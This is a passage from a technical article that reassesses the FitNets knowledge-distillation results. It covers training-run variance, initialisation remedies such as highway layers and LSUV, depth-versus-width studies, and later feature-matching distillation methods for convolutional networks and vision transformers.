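| SVHN | −0.04 | 0.13 | −0.3 |
| MNIST | +0.04 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| AFLW, larger student | +2.36 | 0.34 | 6.9 |

The formula assumes that the two networks' errors are independent. In practice, both networks tend to misclassify the same difficult images, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller than the formula suggests, and the larger margins are somewhat more reliable. The MNIST margin is too small to be reliable even with this adjustment.

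A later experiment gives an estimate of how much accuracy varies by chance between training runs. In *Training Very Deep Networks*, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) trained a 19-layer network modelled on FitNet 4 five times, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.16 points. If FitNet 4 and its teacher varied by the same amount, the difference between them would typically vary by about 0.23 points between pairs of runs, far less than the observed difference of 1.43 points. Their network used a different kind of layer, designed to be easy to train, so ordinary thin networks could well vary more.

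On MNIST, two of their networks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03 points, or two to three images. Two equally good networks might therefore differ by about four images, the size of the student's lead. Networks of similar design can also differ by more than that. *Maxout Networks* reports 45 mistakes for a network of the teacher's general design, ten fewer than the FitNets teacher made and six fewer than the student.

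The same calculations weaken some of the evidence for hints. On MNIST, adding hints to output distillation removed 14 mistakes, about 1.3 standard errors. The 0.65-point improvement in the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network is about 1.5 standard errors. The smaller AFLW student improved by more than five standard errors, the clearest measured benefit of hints over soft targets. The networks that could not train at all without hints are even stronger evidence, unless the particular training settings caused the failures.

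### Other differences between student and teacher

FitNet 4's lead over its teacher on CIFAR-10 is probably real, but the cause is uncertain because the two networks differ in many ways. The student has 19 layers instead of five, and its filters are all 3×3, smaller than the teacher's. Both networks use max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping the largest value in each small window, but only the teacher's windows overlap.

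The training also differed. The teacher learned from the labels by gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. FitNet 4 used RMSProp and the two-stage training. Any of these changes might have improved the student by itself. To separate their effects, the experimenters could have retrained the teacher's architecture with the student's optimiser, or tried more ways of training the student without a teacher.

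A better network of the teacher's kind was also available. *Maxout Networks* reports 90.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the design that Romero and colleagues used, 0.47 points more than their teacher achieved. Compared with that result, FitNet 4's lead falls to 0.96 points and FitNet 2's to 0.41, which is about one standard error.

That comparison is a little unfair to the students, because the published network trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, while Romero and colleagues describe only mirroring. The score of 90.18% is therefore probably fairer for judging what the student added under similar conditions. The higher score is more relevant to the abstract's broader claim that the student outperformed a "state-of-the-art teacher network".

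### The argument in premises

The results and the explanation that Romero and colleagues give for them amount to an argument with three premises:

1. For a given amount of computation, a deeper and thinner network classifies better than a shallower and wider one, provided that training succeeds.
2. Training does not succeed when such a network starts from random weights, whether it learns from the labels or from soft targets.
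3. Hints from a teacher give the network a starting point from which training does succeed.

FitNets concludes that a student trained with hints can exceed its teacher, because the student can use its greater depth.

The student's success can be attributed to the teacher only if premise 2 holds. Without it, the student could still outperform the teacher, but because of its deeper design, and hints would be only one of several ways to train it. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, trained networks modelled on two of the FitNets in a single stage without hints. The premise is also narrower than it may seem, because the failures that support it occurred with one family of networks and the optimisers and starting weights used in 2014.

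The argument also does not require the teacher to have any information about the images that the student could not have learned from the labels. In premise 3, the hint solves an optimisation problem, so another method of reaching good starting weights would serve the same purpose, even without a teacher.

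## Whether a deep, thin network needs a teacher at all

In 2015, two research groups trained networks with almost the same shapes as the FitNets on the true labels alone, and matched or beat the scores Romero and colleagues had obtained with hints. One group changed how the layers connect, and the other chose the initial weights more carefully. Their results contradict the second premise of the FitNets argument, that training fails when a deep, thin network starts from random weights. The first premise, that depth is useful, is better supported.

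### Why the original initial weights could stall training

Romero and colleagues drew each initial weight uniformly from between −0.005 and 0.005. The standard deviation of such weights is 0.005/√3, or about 0.0029. In FitNet 4, a unit that reads a 3×3 patch of 32 channels adds up 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 weighted inputs. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, the typical size of the sum is

√288 × 0.005/√3 ≈ 0.049

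Each layer therefore shrinks the signal to about a twentieth of its size. After 17 convolutional layers, what remains is

0.049¹⁷ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²³

or roughly 10⁻²². The later layers of FitNet 4 are wider and have up to 1,152 inputs per unit, and using the true number for each layer gives about 10⁻²⁰. In both cases the output is practically the same for every image. The gradient shrinks in much the same way as it travels back, so the first layers receive almost no information about how to change.

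This calculation ignores maxout, max-pooling and biases. Maxout and max-pooling keep the largest of several values, so the signal may shrink a little less than calculated, but each layer would have to enlarge it about twentyfold to cancel the effect. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its sum for every image, so it cannot replace the lost information.

The same estimate can be made for the networks with a budget of 30 million multiplications, where Romero and colleagues found the limits of each training method:

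| Layers | Signal left after the convolutional layers | Labels alone | Output distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | Trained | Trained |
| 7 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | Failed | Trained |
| 9 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Failed | Failed |
| 11 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | Failed | Failed |

The failures fit the explanation, but any difficulty that grows with depth would produce the same pattern. The calculation shows why training could stall, but it doesn't show that training had to stall, because hint training succeeded from the same initial weights even though only about 10⁻¹⁴ of the signal would reach FitNet 4's guided layer. RMSProp may explain this success, since it divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a tiny gradient can still produce a normal step.

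Mishkin and Matas provide more direct evidence in *All you need is a good init*. They trained the eleven-layer FitNet 1, which has the same design as the network in the last row of the table. They tried four ways of setting the initial weights, three kinds of nonlinear function and two optimisers, one of them RMSProp, and had no difficulty with any of them. The original range of initial weights is therefore the most likely cause of the failures at this depth.

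### Highway networks

Srivastava and colleagues solved the problem by giving the signal a way around each layer. An ordinary layer replaces its input x with a new output H(x). A highway layer instead outputs a mixture of the two:

y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

The layer computes a separate gate T(x), a number between 0 and 1, for each unit from the same input. At T = 1, the unit behaves like an ordinary one, and at T = 0 it copies its input. For example, if a unit's input is 2.0, its H is 0.1 and its gate is 0.12, it outputs 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.88 × 2.0, or about 1.77.

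The gate has its own weights and bias, which are trained with the rest of the network. Srivastava and colleagues start the bias at a negative value and suggest about −1 for convolutional networks with 10 layers, −2 for 20 and −3 for 30. A bias of −2 sets the gate to about 0.12, so each layer initially passes on 88% of its input. Even if H contributed nothing, about 12% of the signal would survive 17 such layers. The gradient can return along the same path.

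Srivastava and colleagues compared how well highway networks and ordinary ones trained on MNIST at depths of about 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers, with about 5,000 parameters per layer. They tried 100 random combinations of training settings for both kinds of network. The ordinary networks trained very well with 10 and 20 layers but much worse with 50 and 100. At 100 layers, the highway network's training loss was less than a hundredth of the ordinary network's.

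The ordinary networks in this test started from weights scaled to the size of each layer. The FitNets have 11 to 19 layers, which is within the range where such networks trained well, although the MNIST networks were fully connected and the FitNets are convolutional.

Srivastava and colleagues built highway versions of FitNet 1 and FitNet 4 for CIFAR-10, with rectified linear units instead of maxout. They trained each in a single stage, without hints or soft targets.

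| Network | Layers | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FitNets teacher | 5 | 9M | 90.18% |
| FitNet 1, with hints | 11 | 250K | 89.01% |
| Highway version of FitNet 1 | 11 | 236K | 89.18% |
| FitNet 4, with hints | 19 | 2.5M | 91.61% |
| Highway version of FitNet 4 | 19 | 2.3M | 92.46% (best of five runs), 92.28% (mean) |
| Thinner highway network | 32 | 1.25M | 91.20% |

The two eleven-layer networks are effectively tied, with a difference of only 17 test images. For the 19-layer networks, the mean is the fairer figure to compare with FitNet 4's single run, which it exceeds by 0.67 points. The 32-layer network, trained without a teacher, beat the FitNets teacher by about a point with a seventh as many parameters.

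### Better initial weights

Highway layers change the architecture, so they leave open whether an ordinary FitNet can learn from the labels. Mishkin and Matas kept the FitNets architectures and changed the way training starts. Their method, layer-sequential unit-variance initialisation (LSUV), has four steps:

1. Fill each layer with random weights, then convert them into an orthonormal matrix, whose rows or columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. This keeps different units from starting out with similar outputs.
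2. Pass a small batch of training images through the network and measure the variance of the first layer's outputs.
3. Divide that layer's weights by the square root of the variance, which brings the variance close to one. Measure again and repeat if necessary.
4. Do the same for the second layer, and so on to the last.

With the original FitNets weights, the output variance in the calculation above would be about 0.0024. Its square root is 0.049, so the third step would make the weights about 20 times larger. Mishkin and Matas needed between one and five repetitions per layer. The whole procedure, which uses no labels or teacher, took about four seconds for FitNet 4.

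They then trained the networks on the labels by gradient descent with momentum. The table compares the results with those from training with hints, for the FitNet 4 architecture on CIFAR and the six-layer FitNets student on MNIST.

| Start of training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | MNIST error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, followed by output distillation | 91.61% | 64.96% | 0.51% |
| Orthonormal weights without rescaling | 93.78% | 70.44% | 0.48% |
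| LSUV | 93.94% | 70.04% | 0.48% |

Orthonormal weights did about as well without LSUV's rescaling. Their standard deviation in a layer with 288 inputs is already about 0.058, close to the value LSUV produces for the same layer, so the exact scale seems to matter less than the order of magnitude.

Older and simpler methods also worked. Glorot and Bengio proposed Xavier initialisation in 2010, four years before the FitNets paper appeared. It sets the spread of each layer's initial weights from the layer's number of inputs and outputs. With it, FitNet 4 reached 91.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as with hints.

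Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015, rescales each layer's outputs throughout training so that they have a mean of zero and a variance of one over each batch. FitNet 4 reached 92.30% with batch normalisation before the maxout function and 92.98% with it after. Mishkin and Matas describe LSUV as similar to batch normalisation carried out once, before training starts.

Residual connections add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. This gives the signal a direct path, as highway layers do, but without a gate. Combined with LSUV, residual connections produced the best FitNet 4 result, 94.16%.

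A popular initialisation, which He and colleagues designed for rectified linear units, failed with the maxout version of FitNet 4 unless the experimenters used a very small learning rate and capped the gradients. This initialisation makes the weights about √2 times larger than Xavier's to compensate for rectified units discarding negative values. Maxout units don't discard them, so the signal could grow by a factor of √2 in each layer, or about 360 over 17 layers. The residual version with maxout trained only with LSUV. Romero and colleagues were therefore right that networks of this shape were hard to train, but there were remedies that did not involve a teacher.

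### How fair the comparisons are

Both 2015 teams compared their networks with the published FitNets scores and did not retrain the students with hints under their own conditions, which were better in some respects. Unlike Romero and colleagues, Mishkin and Matas randomly shifted the CIFAR training images as well as mirroring them. *Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), a shorter account of that team's work, also mentions random shifts.

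The shifts probably explain part of the improvement on CIFAR-10. The 0.47-point gap between the two published scores for the teacher's design suggests that they raise the score by about half a point. That would be more than enough to explain Xavier's 0.14-point lead over hints. It would also explain most of the highway network's 0.67-point lead, but only about a fifth of LSUV's 2.33-point lead.

The training schedules differed too. Mishkin and Matas trained for 230 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at three points, while the FitNets students could train for up to 500 epochs in each of their two stages. Such details can matter a lot. When Mishkin and Matas switched to RMSProp, their LSUV network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 70.04% to 72.34%.

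MNIST is a cleaner comparison because Mishkin and Matas used no altered images for it. Their network made 48 mistakes and the hint-trained student made 51, which is effectively a tie. Mishkin and Matas's network made about 140 fewer mistakes than the FitNets student trained on the labels alone, so better training helped this architecture slightly more than soft targets and hints together.

The distilled FitNet 4 beat its teacher by 1.43 points on CIFAR-10, but the same architecture trained with LSUV and no distillation beat that teacher by 3.76 points. The student therefore did not need distillation to exceed its teacher, although some of the larger lead comes from newer training methods, which might have improved the teacher as well. These experiments did not test whether hints would still help a well-initialised student.

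### Whether depth was the real advantage

Mishkin and Matas conclude that their results confirm the other main finding of the FitNets paper, that very thin, deep networks perform at least as well as wider, shallower ones. Their evidence has the same weakness as their comparison with hints, because most of the wider networks' scores came from other groups that used different training methods.

Urban and colleagues provide a better test of depth, because they tuned each student separately and used the same teacher ensemble for all of them:

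| Convolutional layers | Accuracy with 1M parameters | Accuracy with 31.6M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 90.7% | 92.3% |
| 4 | 91.3% | 92.6% |

A student with four convolutional layers and 1 million parameters beat one with two layers and over 30 times as many parameters, but each extra layer helped less than the one before. Among students with no convolutional layers and 31.6 million parameters, accuracy peaked at 74.3% with two hidden layers and fell to 71.5% with five.

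Urban and colleagues also trained networks on the labels alone, and two of these resemble the FitNets teacher and FitNet 4 in size. The one with three convolutional layers and 10 million parameters scored 91.2%, and the one with eight convolutional layers and 2.5 million parameters scored 92.77%. The difference of 1.57 points is close to FitNet 4's margin over its teacher, although neither network had a teacher. The two also differed in filter size and fully connected layers, so depth may not account for the whole difference.

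### Depth against width in recent models

Most recent research on depth and width concerns transformers, the networks used in language models. Each transformer layer combines information from different positions in a text, then processes each position separately. The width is the number of values the network keeps for each position. Nearly all transformers now have residual connections and a form of normalisation, so they can be trained with dozens of layers without hints.

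Deeper networks still do better in some experiments. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a small language model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. To choose its shape, they trained a 36-layer network and a wider 9-layer one, each with 1.01 billion parameters (not counting the table of word representations) and the same amount of computation. The deeper network scored consistently higher on standard tests. The team compared only two shapes, so they could not tell at what depth the benefit ends.

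In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) tested more shapes and found that the benefit ends fairly early. The table gives the text-prediction loss (lower is better) for their networks with 1.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

| Layers | Width | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,560 | 2.847 |
| 24 | 1,792 | 2.821 |
| 48 | 1,280 | 2.839 |
| 64 | 1,152 | 2.897 |
| 80 | 1,024 | 2.978 |

These results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues, since a 9-layer model may be too shallow. Fahim and Karim argue that in very deep models the gradient becomes too weak by the time it reaches the early layers, which is a milder form of the problem in the FitNets calculation. But they trained each shape once, all with the same peak learning rate, so poor tuning may account for part of the loss in the deepest models.

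*Falcon Perception* (2026), which tests a model that handles both images and text, also found the best shapes in the middle of the range. It compares five networks with about 300 million parameters each. The best network had 42 layers and a width of 512, and it scored 54.0 on a measure of classification quality. The second best, with 20 layers and a width of 768, scored 53.2, while a 54-layer network with a width of 448 scored 50.0.

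How much depth helps also depends on how the layers connect. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten transformer designs at about 400 million parameters, tuning the learning rate for each. In the standard design, each layer adds its output to a single running total. Hyper-connections keep several totals and learn how to mix them, while attention residuals let each layer draw directly on the outputs of all earlier layers.

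| Design | Loss with 16 layers (width 1,216) | Loss with 32 layers (width 896) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

The standard design got worse as it became deeper and thinner, while attention residuals and hyper-connections kept improving up to 70 layers. At 1.6 billion parameters, attention residuals still benefited from depth, but hyper-connections no longer showed a clear improvement.

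Wang and colleagues also tested whether the 32-layer models use all their layers by swapping pairs of layers in the last three-quarters of each network and measuring the effect on the loss. In the standard design, about 8% of the swaps changed the loss by more than 15%, compared with 35% for hyper-connections and 46% for attention residuals. Many of the later layers in the standard design were therefore nearly interchangeable. A network can train successfully at a given depth and still gain little from that depth. Romero and colleagues did not have to consider this possibility when their deepest networks would not train at all.

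Two further studies suggest that the best depth depends on the task. *Sliding Networks* (2026) reports a lower training loss with fewer blocks of layers at a fixed size, but describes the effect as specific to the task and the training method. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) reports that networks with 100,000 parameters and one to ten layers were about equally accurate on problems about graphs (sets of points joined by lines), but the shallow ones trained and ran much faster.

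Larger models also need more computation and memory when they are deeper. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of layers from 16 to 70 while keeping the number of parameters about the same, the computation needed to read a text of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) rose by nearly half. The memory needed to store intermediate results for that text more than doubled.

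## Matching hidden layers compared with matching outputs

Better initial weights and residual connections removed the problem that Romero and colleagues had designed hints to solve. Researchers kept matching hidden layers anyway, because a teacher's features might contain information that its outputs lack. Plain FitNets-style feature matching usually helps a modern network less than output distillation does, but some methods that compare features in other ways help more.

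### What each method constrains

Output distillation constrains only the student's predictions. Two students that give the same logits for every training image have the same loss, even if their hidden layers respond to quite different parts of the image.

A hint constrains the features behind the student's predictions. The regressor must be able to compute the teacher's features from the student's guided layer, but that layer can also carry information the teacher's layer lacks, because the regressor can give that information zero weight.

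A student that matched its teacher's outputs on every image would have the same accuracy as the teacher, but a student that perfectly matched one of the teacher's middle layers could still do better, because its upper layers could make better use of the same features.

The regressor also allows the two networks to arrange their features differently. Suppose the guided layer outputs a vector v at some position, and a linear regressor W predicts the hint as Wv. If a second student outputs Av, where A is any invertible matrix, the regressor WA⁻¹ makes the same prediction, since WA⁻¹Av = Wv. The student can therefore reorder, rescale or mix its channels without raising the hint loss.

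No regressor can restore information that the guided layer has lost. If a linear regressor reads one position at a time and the guided layer has d channels, its predictions cover at most d dimensions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the average squared size of the hint along its principal directions, the perpendicular directions in which it is largest. The average squared error is then at least

Σ λᵢ, summed over all i > d

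For example, if the components of a four-channel hint have squared sizes of 50, 30, 15 and 5, the lowest error a two-channel student can reach is 20, a fifth of the total, by reproducing the two largest components. If the smallest component separates cats from dogs, learning it barely changes the hint loss.

The 3×3 regressor in FitNets loosens this limit. With an 80-channel guided layer, it uses 720 numbers from nine neighbouring positions to predict the 192 channels at one position. But the whole guided layer in the earlier example has only 5,120 outputs, which in general cannot determine all 6,912 numbers in the hint.

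### Practical differences

Matching hidden layers requires access to the teacher's hidden activations, while output distillation needs only its logits or probabilities. Output distillation also works with an ensemble as teacher, because averaging the members' predictions gives a single set of targets. Averaging their hidden layers would not give meaningful targets, because channel 5 in one network does not correspond to channel 5 in another.

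In other cases, the outputs cannot be matched because the usual comparison of class probabilities is undefined. *Contrastive Representation Distillation* (Tian, Krishnan and Isola, 2019) gives the example of transferring features from a network for photographs to one for sound or depth measurements.

In *LIT*, Koratana, Kang and colleagues (2018) had the same difficulty with an image generator, which outputs pixels. They matched only hidden layers and cut the generator from 18 convolutional layers to 10, copying the uncompressed layers from the teacher. The student scored 5.84 and the teacher 6.43 on FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better). The same 10-layer design scored 6.56 when trained from scratch, so the student needed the teacher's help to beat the teacher's score.

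Feature methods also require the experimenter to make more choices, starting with which layers to pair. Methods that add a feature loss to the output loss need a weight for it, because the feature loss has no natural scale. For instance, doubling all the features in both networks quadruples the loss. In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) got better results when they rescaled the features to a standard length and reduced the weight during training.

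### What later methods match

Zagoruyko and Komodakis proposed matching where a layer is active instead of what each channel computes. At every position in a feature map, they square the activations and add them up over the channels, which gives an "attention map" with one number per position. Activations of (3, 4) and (5, 0) both give 25, so the student can distribute its activations across channels differently from the teacher. The method needs no regressor, because maps from layers of different widths have the same form.

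They compared this with FitNets-style matching of the full features on CIFAR-10. The table gives the median error over five runs. WRN-16-2 is a wide residual network with 16 layers and a width factor of 2, and NIN is an older convolutional design.

| Teacher | Student | Teacher's error | Student alone | Full features | Attention maps | Output distillation | Attention maps and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
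| NIN-wide | NIN-thin | 7.28% | 9.38% | 9.05% | 8.93% | 8.55% | 8.33% |
| WRN-16-2 | WRN-16-1 | 6.31% | 8.77% | 8.51% | 7.93% | 7.41% | 7.51% |
| WRN-40-1 | WRN-16-1 | 6.58% | 8.77% | 8.62% | 8.25% | 8.39% | 8.01% |
| WRN-40-2 | WRN-16-2 | 5.23% | 6.31% | 6.24% | 5.85% | 6.08% | 5.71% |

Matching the full features reduced error by at most 0.33 points and was worse than output distillation for every pair. Matching attention maps helped more, although they contain less information, perhaps because a thin student can reproduce them. It beat output distillation for the two pairs with a 40-layer teacher and a 16-layer student. Matching both attention maps and outputs gave the lowest student error for three of the four pairs, but no student did as well as its teacher.

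*A Gift from Knowledge Distillation* (Yim, Joo and colleagues, 2017) matches the relation between two layers. For every pair of channels, one from each layer, the method multiplies their activations at each position and averages the products over the image. The resulting table describes how the features change between the layers, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's table before it trains on the task.

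*Relational Knowledge Distillation* (2019) trains the student to reproduce the distances between pairs of examples in the teacher's feature space and the angles formed by groups of three. If the teacher places two cats close together and a truck far away, the student should do the same. The student's feature space can have fewer dimensions than the teacher's.

Tian, Krishnan and Isola criticise losses that treat each output dimension separately for ignoring how the dimensions vary together. Their contrastive loss pulls together the student's and teacher's features for the same image and pushes apart those for different images. The student's features must contain enough information to pick out the matching image from many others, but they do not have to reproduce every value in the teacher's features.

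Koratana and colleagues kept the direct comparison of features but changed the student's inputs. Their method, LIT, divides both networks into the same number of blocks. During training, each student block after the first receives the features from the teacher's previous block and learns to reproduce those from the teacher's corresponding block. An upper block therefore gets sensible inputs even while the student's lower blocks are still untrained. The two networks must have the same width where the blocks meet, so LIT needs no regressor and makes the student shallower instead of thinner. A final stage of output distillation trains the whole student.

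They tested LIT with 110-layer teachers and 20-layer students on CIFAR-10, using residual networks (ResNet) and a variant called ResNeXt:

| Training method | ResNet student | ResNeXt student |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 93.25% | 94.72% |
| Output distillation | 92.75% | 94.42% |
| One hidden layer matched, as in FitNets | 92.68% | 94.18% |
| Several hidden layers matched, without the teacher's inputs | 90.42% | 91.27% |

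Koratana and colleagues conclude that standard hint training is "not effective" for modern deep networks. That is a little strong, since matching one layer did little harm, though it didn't help. The ResNet student trained this way got only seven fewer test images right than the one trained by output distillation. Matching several layers clearly hurt the student unless each block received the teacher's features as input.

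### What benchmarks call "FitNet"

Many later papers include a "FitNet" baseline, which usually does badly. Much of this evidence comes from RepDistiller, the code that Tian, Krishnan and Isola published with their method. *Discriminative and Consistent Representation Distillation* (2024) calls the RepDistiller protocol a common standard, and *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) still builds on its code and pretrained teachers.

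RepDistiller's FitNet adds the hint loss to the label loss throughout training, instead of following the original method's two stages. It leaves out the soft targets by default, so the benchmark compares hidden-layer matching alone with output distillation alone.

*Contrastive Representation Distillation via Multi-Scale Feature Decoupling* (Wang, Chen and Wang, 2025) uses the same training settings and reports results for 14 pairs of networks on CIFAR-100. The table shows five of these pairs. Its last two columns give results for the contrastive method of Tian, Krishnan and Isola and the newer one from this paper.

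| Teacher | Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student alone | "FitNet" | Output distillation | Contrastive (2019) | Contrastive (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | ResNet-32 | 74.31% | 71.14% | 71.06% | 73.08% | 73.48% | 74.61% |
| ResNet-32×4 | ResNet-8×4 | 79.42% | 72.50% | 73.50% | 73.33% | 75.48% | 77.43% |
| WRN-40-2 | WRN-16-2 | 75.61% | 73.26% | 73.58% | 74.92% | 75.45% | 76.66% |
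| VGG-13 | VGG-8 | 74.64% | 70.36% | 71.02% | 72.98% | 73.94% | 75.65% |
| ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | 79.34% | 64.60% | 63.16% | 67.35% | 69.11% | 71.51% |

One of the 14 pairs has the same figure printed for nine methods, apparently by mistake. In the other 13, the FitNet baseline beat output distillation only twice and did worse than the student trained without a teacher four times. The 2019 contrastive method beat output distillation in all 13. Hidden layers can therefore be more useful than outputs, depending on how the loss compares them. Attention maps, which had worked well between similar networks, lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy by more than five points with both of its teachers.

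These results provide little evidence for or against the original claim for FitNets. Most of the students are shallower than their teachers, and all of them train well from random weights. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also added their FitNets-style loss during ordinary training. The one-layer version that Koratana and colleagues tested is probably closer to the original, if it ended with output distillation as LIT does.

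The newer contrastive method averages over regions of several sizes in each feature map, so the student learns from parts of the image as well as the whole. Wang, Chen and Wang report that six of their 14 students beat their teachers, based on results averaged over three runs. VGG-8, for example, was 4.28 points behind its teacher when trained alone and 1.01 points ahead after distillation.

At least three of these six teachers were easy to beat. All three were the same WRN-40-2, which had an accuracy of 75.61%. The same architecture reached 80.34% as the student of a ResNet-32×4, so the teacher was nearly five points below what its design could achieve. A student can also beat this teacher without feature matching, as WRN-16-2 did when it reached 76.24% with an improved form of output distillation.

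The best choice of layers varied with the student. WRN-40-2 did better when it matched only the last feature layer (80.81%) than when it matched three (80.34%). ShuffleNetV2, a small network designed for phones, improved from 78.16% to 78.67% with the two extra layers.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a vector with one value per channel. Feature matching has been less reliable for these models than for convolutional networks. Tian, Xu and Li (2025), in *Distillation Dynamics*, studied this problem with a 24-layer teacher, CaiT-S24 (47 million parameters, 384 channels), and a 12-layer student, DeiT-Tiny (5.7 million parameters, 192 channels).

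All the students learned from the teacher's outputs on ImageNet, and most also matched some of its features. One feature loss followed FitNets in using a learned projector to convert the student's features to the teacher's width. Unlike in FitNets, this loss applied throughout training. The other loss compared the spatial frequencies of the feature maps, meaning their coarse and fine patterns. The table shows the main results after 300 epochs.

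| Features matched in addition to the outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.99% |
| Frequencies, first and last layers | 77.08% |
| Frequencies, first layer | 77.00% |
| Frequencies, last layer | 76.83% |
| Frequencies, last eight layers | 76.69% |
| Projected features, first layer | 76.86% |
| Projected features, last layer | 76.72% |
| Projected features, first and last layers | 76.80% |

Of the ten feature-matching runs at this length, four beat output distillation, the best by only 0.09 points, or 45 of the 50,000 validation images. All three runs with the FitNets-style loss did slightly worse than output distillation. When training was extended to 500 epochs, output distillation reached 78.07%, ahead of the 77.59% reached by the student that also matched the last layer's frequencies.

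Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The formula used earlier for the FitNets margins gives a standard error of about 0.27 points here, as large as the deficit from projecting the last layer. Every run that matched only late layers fell below the baseline, which is more telling than the size of any single difference.

Tian, Xu and Li also halved the weight of the last-layer frequency loss, expecting to reduce the harm, but accuracy fell from 76.83% to 76.48%. They conclude that matching the teacher's last layer pushes training in the wrong direction, even at a low weight. But the student scored 76.99% with a weight of zero. Since accuracy fell and then rose as the weight decreased, the differences could also be random variation between runs.

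They attribute this to the teacher processing images in two phases. They measured the entropy of each layer's activations, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly. Entropy fell through roughly the first nine layers and then rose. They argue that the late layers spread information across all 384 channels, which a 192-channel student cannot copy, and that trying to do so disrupts the student's own development.

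A student trained only on the teacher's outputs still developed a U shape. But the student that matched the frequencies of the first and last layers had almost no U shape and scored highest, so the shape can't be essential for accuracy.

### Why a narrow student struggles, and two remedies

Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch*, examined the width problem more directly by measuring how many directions in the teacher's 384-dimensional feature space are needed to capture 95% of the energy (the sum of squared values) in its last layer. When each image had its own set of directions, 61 were enough for about 99% of images. When all images shared one set, 302 were needed.

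Each image is therefore easy to compress, but different images need different directions. A fixed linear projector must use the same directions for every image, and with a 192-channel student it can reach at most 192. This limits the projector, but not severely, because 167 shared directions capture 80% of the energy for about 99% of images.

A further piece of evidence, from Tian, Xu and Li, is much weaker. They applied a Fourier transform across the channels of each patch, found that capturing 90% of the energy takes about 90% of the frequencies, and inferred that each patch uses most of the available channels. But a vector with only one non-zero channel has a perfectly even spectrum, so this test cannot distinguish a patch that uses one channel from one that uses all of them.

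Two changes to the student were tried. **Lift** adds a linear projector from 192 to 384 channels after the last layer. Unlike the FitNets regressor, this projector is kept after training. **WideLast** replaces the student's last transformer block with one that is 384 channels wide. Because the whole block is wider, it can transform different images in different ways.

With these changes, the best students reached 77.53% (Lift) and 78.23% (WideLast), compared with 74.86% for the unmodified student trained without a teacher. Both results include output distillation, so the next table separates the contributions. Its figures for output distillation on the plain student come from *Distillation Dynamics*, which used the same teacher, student design and number of epochs.

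| Student | No teacher | Features only | Outputs only | Outputs and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DeiT-Tiny | 74.86% | 75.07% | 76.99% | 77.08% |
| With Lift | 75.41% | 76.61% | 77.23% | 77.53% |
| With WideLast | 75.54% | 77.15% | 77.88% | 78.23% |

Both changes made feature matching more useful. On its own, it added 0.21 points to the plain student, 1.20 with Lift and 1.61 with WideLast. But output distillation helped more in every row, and adding feature matching to it gained only another 0.30 points with Lift and 0.35 with WideLast, each little more than one standard error.

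The changes also helped without any teacher, by 0.55 points for Lift and 0.68 for WideLast. Tian, Xu and Li take this as evidence that the plain student's narrow last layer limited its performance. WideLast has 27% more parameters than the plain student, so they also trained a student that was slightly wider in every layer and had 29% more. Without a teacher, this student scored 75.15% and WideLast scored 75.54%. With frequency matching, the scores were 75.61% and 76.53%. Extra width helped more at the end of the network than spread across every layer.

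The case for Lift as a better architecture is less convincing. A linear projector followed by a linear classifier is equivalent to a single linear classifier, so unless a normalisation step comes between them, Lift cannot compute anything the plain student could not, and any benefit must come from easier training. The gain also depended on which features the classifier used. Lift scored 75.41% without a teacher when the classifier averaged over all the patches, but 74.60%, less than the plain student, when it used a single summary token, as DeiT normally does.

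Results with another teacher, DeiT3-Small, depended on the weight of the feature loss. This teacher also has 384 channels, but it was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset with many more classes. Matching its frequencies lowered the plain student's accuracy at every weight tried, to as low as 71.72%. With Lift and a squared-error loss, accuracy was 75.88% at a weight of 0.005 and 74.77% at 0.2.

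In that last run, the feature loss began at 460.6. Multiplied by 0.2, it added about 92 to the total loss, while the label loss of a network guessing among 1,000 classes is about 6.9. The student was therefore trained at first almost entirely to copy features, many of which may have been irrelevant to its own task.

The 2026 study also changes the explanation of why convolutional networks are easier to distil. Tian, Xu and Li had suggested in *Distillation Dynamics* that these networks leave much of their channel capacity unused. They later found the same pattern in ResNets as in transformers, and now point instead to the equal width of the last layers in common ResNet pairs. In a small test with a FitNet loss, a ResNet-18 scored 70.66% alone, 71.04% with a teacher of equal width and 70.81% with a teacher four times as wide. This agrees with the new explanation, although Tian, Xu and Li call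 the difference small.

### Language models

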